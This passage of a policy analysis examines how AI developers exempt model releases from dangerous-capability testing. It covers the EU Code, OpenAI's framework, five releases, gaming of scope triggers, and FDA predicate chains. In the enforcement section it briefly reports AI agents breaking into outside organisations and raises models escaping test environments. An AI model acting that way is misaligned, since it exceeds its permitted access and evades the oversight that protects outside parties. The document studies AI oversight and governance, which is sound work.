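A claim can also fail later, if the reference model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. This rule is valuable because companies' own frameworks rarely cover what happens to models cleared by a comparison that no longer holds. But six months is a long time for a model to stay in public use on a discredited argument. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 two months apart, so a developer might replace the model before the deadline without ever finishing its assessment.

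### How OpenAI wrote the rules into its framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as the public summary of the framework the Code requires. For its most capable models, OpenAI promises to determine every six months whether to update the report. The wording is close to the Code's, but looser in several places:

| | Code of Practice | OpenAI | METR's template, November 2025 |
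|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send the AI Office an updated report | Determine whether to update the report | Repeat the full assessment |
| Exception for no change | Capabilities, behaviour and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" | As in the Code |
| Exception for a coming release | The developer "will place" a more capable model on the market in less than a month | OpenAI "plan[s] to release" one in less than a month | As in the Code |
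| Exception for similarity | Similarly safe or safer for each identified risk | Similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2 | As in the Code |

(Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance through access to tools.)

The word "materially" lets OpenAI skip an update after a change it considers small, even where the Code would require one. OpenAI's exception also doesn't mention changes in behaviour or access to tools. OpenAI separately promises to update a report whenever something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, and gives further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples. This promise covers the most important changes, but only after OpenAI has recognised them as important, whereas a fixed date requires a developer to check even when it sees no reason to.

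OpenAI may find it hard to meet the Code's standard for similarity, because the Code requires a comparison for each identified risk and harmful manipulation is always one of them. OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may suit many manipulation risks better than testing before release. Without suitable benchmarks for manipulation, OpenAI could hardly show that a new model scores no higher than the old one. It could still claim similarity for biology or cyberattacks and skip the outside evaluations for those risks.

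The lighter evaluations in OpenAI's framework are optional, even when OpenAI has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. The Code makes these evaluations a commitment and requires the developer to justify its choice of trigger points. METR's draft template is much more specific, with an evaluation at each doubling of effective compute, after each stage of post-training, and before the model gets new tools, though METR does not present it as a recommendation. The public version of OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which updates will lead to a test, but OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

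### How long could a report go without an update?

The exception for a coming release has an obvious purpose, since there is little point in rewriting a report on a model that a better one will replace in three weeks. But it has no limit on how often a developer can use it. Suppose that a developer completes a report on 1 January 2027 and then releases something more capable on the 15th of every month:

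| Six-month review | Age of the report | Next release | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 6 months | 15 July 2027 | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | 12 months | 15 January 2028 | Yes |
| 1 July 2028 | 18 months | 15 July 2028 | Yes |

The six-month clause alone would never require an update. This matters less if each monthly release is a new model, because each then needs its own report when it reaches the market, and the AI Office always has recent information about the developer's strongest model. Only the report on the January model gets old, and after a few months that model would probably no longer be among the developer's most capable.

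If the monthly releases are improved versions of one model, the old report may be the only one. The Code requires a new assessment before release if a deliberate change materially undermines the case for acceptable risk, so a large jump in capability would still trigger an update. A series of small gains might not, which is part of the reason for the six-month review. However, an improved version of the same model is arguably not "a more capable model". If so, the exception wouldn't apply and the update would be due on 1 July 2027. Neither the Code nor OpenAI's framework makes clear whether an improved version counts.

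OpenAI's wording adds a second problem when a planned release is delayed. Suppose that on 1 July 2027 a company plans a release for 15 July, skips the update, and then postpones the release until December. Under the Code, the update is overdue, because the exception applies only if the company puts a better model on the market within a month. Under OpenAI's wording, having the plan on 1 July is enough, and the clause does not require the company to reconsider before 1 January 2028. The report on its most capable model would be 11 months old when the new model came out in December. OpenAI has signed the Code and could not use its own wording as a defence against it, but its staff will presumably work from the company's document.

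### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

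The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), one open question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

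The October requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects. A company could have cited similarity in its reply, since it is one of only two reasons the Code accepts for having no outside evaluator, but the replies are not public. By early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have claimed that a model was "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2. The AI Office may have received such claims privately, because a successful claim removes the duty to publish. Google's argument that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's argument for Opus 5 have the same form, but both companies made them under their own frameworks.

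## What the cases share and how scope criteria can be gamed

In all five releases, the developer decided how much to test its own model. The companies gave different reasons, and they differed even more in how much evidence they published.

| Release | Ground given | Written rule invoked | Who decided | Known testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Not a "frontier" model | OpenAI's scope clause and the 2023 White House commitments | OpenAI | Refusals, jailbreaks and similar; unclear whether it tested dangerous capabilities | No system card; general safety scores after a month |
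| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | An "experimental" release | None | Google | Four dangerous capability areas, on dates it has not given | A short card after 22 days; dangerous capability results after 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | An incremental update | The "notably more capable" rule | Anthropic | Automated tests that the rule did not require | Reasons and scores at release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, February 2026 | A smaller model with no "plausible chance" of reaching High | The "plausible chance" test in OpenAI's scope clause | OpenAI | "Baseline evaluations" that it did not name | One sentence at release, without scores |
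| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No more capable than Mythos 5 | A practice, set out in the system card, of omitting costly tests for models that do not push the frontier | Anthropic | Automated tests, plus outside cyber tests; no human trials in biology | Reasons and scores at release |

How much a developer published depended more on the company than on the ground it gave for its decision. Anthropic published reasons and scores both times, which also gave its critics more material. OpenAI gave only a label for GPT-4.1 and, ten months later, only one sentence about Spark's tests. The following month, it explained its biology rating for GPT-5.4 mini much better. Because these five cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, they are weak evidence of how common each practice is.

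### A simple model of gaming

A scope trigger can't measure a model's danger directly, because that is the purpose of the assessment. It relies on a proxy, such as a label, the model's size, its training compute or an overall benchmark score, and requires an assessment when the proxy reaches a threshold. A developer can game the trigger if there is a way to bring the proxy below the threshold while leaving the actual danger almost unchanged.

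Doing so pays if

k < a + p × s

where k is the cost of changing the proxy, a is the cost of the assessment, p is the chance that the assessment finds the model over a capability threshold, and s is the cost of the safeguards and delay that would follow.

Suppose an assessment takes two weeks, and a model over the threshold needs another ten weeks of work on safeguards. If a model has a 5% chance of being over the threshold, skipping the assessment saves two and a half weeks on average. If the chance is 50%, it saves seven. The incentive to skip the assessment is therefore strongest for the models that most need it. Some proxies are also much easier to change than others. Changing a label costs almost nothing, while a smaller model costs money to train and usually performs worse.

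Developers also have reasons not to game a trigger. They risk lawsuits and bad publicity, and most of their staff presumably don't want to help cause a catastrophe. These deterrents are part of k, and they get stronger as outsiders become more likely to notice the gaming.

A rule can fail in the same way without bad intent. Employees who believe a model is safe and have a launch date to meet may settle on the first reasonable interpretation of the rule that exempts it.

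### Ways to stay below a trigger

None of the five cases proves that a developer deliberately avoided a test, but a case can still show that a criterion reduced testing or delayed publication for a reason unrelated to danger.

The easiest way to game scope criteria is to choose a label that puts the release outside them. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro delayed publication of its model card, but whether it also delayed the dangerous capability tests is unknown. California's law now prevents large developers from using labels this way for models above its compute threshold. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" was less arbitrary, because it at least described the model's general ability.

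A developer can also choose a favourable reference model, which is easier when there are several to choose from, even if the comparison itself is honest. Suppose a new model and three assessed models are equally capable, so that only chance decides their order on a test. The new model has a 50% chance of scoring below a reference model that the developer named in advance, but a 75% chance of scoring below at least one of the three.

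In the Opus 5 case, Anthropic helped its argument about novel weapons by using Mythos 5 as the reference model instead of the publicly available Fable 5. The choice may have made little difference, since Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. The policy that covered Opus 4.1 ruled out this kind of choice by naming the last comprehensively assessed model as the reference. The EU's Code requires a sound reference model but lets the developer pick among those that qualify.

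Developers can also use rivals' models as a reference. OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that has drawn criticism (Fortune, 2025). The clause doesn't excuse OpenAI from testing. But Stelling and colleagues found that several of the 12 frameworks they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

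None of the cases shows a developer splitting one advance into small steps to avoid an assessment. The rule for Opus 4.1 mostly prevented this, and Google's rule for updates works similarly. Anthropic's current policy permits more splitting between its periodic Risk Reports. The EU's Code seems to rule it out, though not explicitly.

Shrinking a model lowers its size and usually its training compute, but may leave much of its dangerous ability intact. Spark shows only that a developer can rely on an argument from small size without publishing scores. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to make Spark small, since it designed the model for real-time coding and released it as the first milestone of a partnership with the chip company Cerebras. California's law permits this route out of scope for distilled models, and the EU's AI Act closes part of it.

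Developers can exploit the timing of a release if a rule makes an exception for models that a stronger one will soon replace. The EU's Code and OpenAI's framework both have such an exception for six-monthly updates, but no case shows a developer abusing it. Opus 5 came out just too late for Anthropic's August Risk Report. This was probably a coincidence, since any report needs a cut-off and Anthropic published its analysis of Opus 5 in the card.

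A developer can change the rule instead of the model or its release date. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. A draft is not a commitment, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. But anyone who had planned to hold the company to those thresholds could no longer do so.

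### Telling gaming from honest sorting

Most exemptions are probably honest, and a good rule should exempt many releases. As Zvi wrote about Opus 4.1, nobody wants a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to need a full round of tests. Assessing the strongest model thoroughly and relying on the results for weaker ones is also a sensible way to use scarce experts, but outsiders may be unable to distinguish this from choosing a convenient reference model.

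Developers rarely document their intent, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Anthropic ran tests on Opus 4.1 that its policy did not require, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do. Google published results for Gemini 3 Pro while the model was still a preview, which also suggests that the company was not avoiding scrutiny. The late date of the clause that OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1 looks more suspicious, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the clause to exempt the model.

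A policy shouldn't depend on proving intent, because releasing an untested model with a dangerous ability does the same harm whether the developer gamed the trigger or made an honest mistake.

### How many releases get a full assessment?

There appears to be no public count of how many releases had a full dangerous capability assessment, a reduced one or none. The nearest thing is *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), which gathers 22 of the model and system cards that developers publish, about 476,000 words in total. It finds the cards hard to compare, because developers run different tests, and even when two of them use the same benchmark they may use different tools or settings.

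A collection of cards can't provide the missing count because it leaves out releases that never had a card. The project's online index of 28 models includes only one of the five releases in the table, Opus 5. It lists GPT-5.3-Codex but not Spark. A proper count would have to start from a list of every release, including updates, small models and new modes, and record which dangerous capability tests each one had.

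The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either, because it scored frameworks rather than releases, but several of its findings bear on scope. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, with Anthropic far ahead at 75%. Most of these companies' public frameworks therefore give no assurance that anyone independent of the product team checks an exemption.

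The study also gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 in August 2026 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

### Medical devices: what happens when comparison replaces testing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long let makers of medical devices use a comparison in place of full testing. Under a route called 510(k), it can clear a new device as "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which requires clinical trials. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2008 and 2017 the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and approved an average of 31 a year through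 premarket approval.

The predicate has the same role as a reference model. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that comparing a new device with its predicate can show at most that the new device adds no new hazard. If the predicate has a flaw, the new device may inherit it.

Comparisons can also form long chains. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one that began with a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. The FDA accepted it as the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disease, and in 2008 accepted that software as the predicate for a test that identifies where a cancer started. All three use a computer to compare samples with a database, but they have very different medical purposes.

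*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced such chains for all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Most cited only one or two predicates, but those had predicates of their own, and the median mesh had 33 ancestors across about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with known predicates, 52 went back to products sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not yet have to prove safety or effectiveness. Eleven ancestral meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of them.

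Three of the ancestral meshes were later recalled for design or material flaws that seriously harmed patients. By then they had been on sale for three to five years, long enough to become predicates for other devices. Twelve of the 74 recent meshes (16%) still descended from at least one of them.

Devices that cite recalled predicates are also more likely to be recalled themselves. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations (2023)* found that devices whose predicates had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one too (95% interval, 3.6 to 11.4). In a separate analysis reported by MedTech Dive, devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, so age alone doesn't make a predicate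 a bad reference.

Small changes also carry risk, even for devices that went through the full process. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Some of this may be because manufacturers modify complicated or troublesome devices more often.

### Limits of the comparison

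These figures do not show that full testing would have prevented the recalls. Dubin and colleagues found that 27.1% of fully reviewed devices were later recalled, compared with 10.7% of those cleared by comparison. The fully reviewed devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA watches them more closely, so their higher recall rate doesn't show that clearance by comparison is safer. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 193 high-risk devices in which most features of the devices and their trials did not predict serious recalls.

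The finding about recalled predicates has also drawn the objection, quoted by RAPS (2023), that a recall may result from a later change to a product or from unforeseen circumstances, and that nobody can know at clearance whether a predicate will be recalled. This is a fair defence of the original decision, but it does little to justify relying on a predicate after its recall.

Surgical mesh usually causes harm through a defect, while the worry about an AI model is often that it could be capable enough to help someone do harm. Developers can rerun automated tests on an old and a new model within days, which is much easier than repeating a clinical trial. But AI developers usually decide for themselves whether a new model is equivalent to an old one, whereas the FDA makes that decision for devices. AI also lacks a long record of recalls that would show which comparisons failed.

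The strongest lesson is therefore that in a chain of exemptions, each comparison can look reasonable while the underlying evidence gets older and thinner. This is a reason to record which model each exemption relies on, so that others can trace the chain and find every release that depends on a faulty assessment.

The FDA has been slow to fix the problem. Its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) proposed that manufacturers choose predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. The document is a non-binding draft, and a later FDA list of planned guidance marks it "Under Construction".

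### Which remedy closes which route

| Remedy | Routes it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test by default, with written exemptions | Naming; most shrinking | Weak arguments for an exemption | Tests on many harmless releases |
| Publish the evidence for each exemption | None outright, but makes a favourable reference model or an unsupported claim about size easier to spot | Anything readers lack the data to check | Staff time; some risk of helping attackers |
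| Compare with the last fully tested model | Splitting; most choice of reference model | Naming; a jump in one skill that an overall score hides | More full assessments; rerunning tests on old models |
| Set a time limit | Slow splitting; repeated postponement | Jumps before the deadline | Retesting models that have barely changed |
| Give the decision to an outsider | Naming; self-serving choices and interpretations | Errors in the developer's evidence | Delay, expert staff and access to secrets |

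Developers can test releases by default if the default tests are automated. Suppose a developer makes 30 releases a year. Two weeks of expert testing for each would take 60 weeks of a team's time. Three days of automated tests for each would take 90 working days, or 18 weeks, and much of that is computer time. Anthropic ran automated tests on both Opus 4.1 and Opus 5, so the approach is practical. The developer could still exempt a release that changes only the price or the interface, but would have to write down why. The main weakness is that automated tests can miss an ability that only experts would draw out, so a surprising score, or a model close to a threshold, should lead to expert testing.

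Publishing evidence takes the least work when a developer has already run the tests. OpenAI had results from Spark's baseline evaluations and could have added a short table to its announcement. A useful statement would name the reference model, give both models' scores in each dangerous area, describe how the testers set up the models and list the tests they skipped. It should also be short, because few readers will look for an exemption in a document as long as the average system card in Campsie and colleagues' collection, which they put at about 30,700 words. Some details of biological or hacking tests could help an attacker, but a developer can usually publish scores without them.

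A fixed reference model would stop a developer from picking a more favorable comparison. The developer should also set the acceptable margin before it sees the results. Comparing against a fixed reference gets harder as models improve, because scores on old benchmarks cluster near the maximum and harder replacements have no earlier results to compare with. The developer then has to keep the old model available and run the new tests on it too. It would also need to do full assessments more often, because a model cleared by comparison could never become the next reference.

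A time limit between full assessments works best as a backstop. It catches gradual capability growth that no single release reveals, provided that it is counted from the last full assessment and still applies when a release is planned. Anthropic extended its limit from three months to six because a short limit can lead to rushed tests, but a long limit gives rapid gains in hacking, like those OpenAI reported in 2025, more time to go unassessed.

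Having an outsider decide goes furthest, because it removes the developer's power to interpret its own rule. In the EU, if a developer argues that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. But the FDA also decides every 510(k) application, and it still accepted the chains that Zargar and Carr traced. An outsider who applies a weak rule to thin evidence will approve poorly justified exemptions. Reviewing every release would also require experts whom governments find hard to recruit, and could delay harmless updates.

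A version requiring less work would send an outside reviewer only the exemptions for models near a threshold, or for models that outscore their reference model on a dangerous capability test. Spark's exemption would have been sent because its parent was near the cyber threshold, and Opus 5's because it outscored Mythos 5 on several biology tests. Opus 4.1's probably would have been too, because it solved two more Cybench challenges than its reference model, unless the rule allowed for differences that small.
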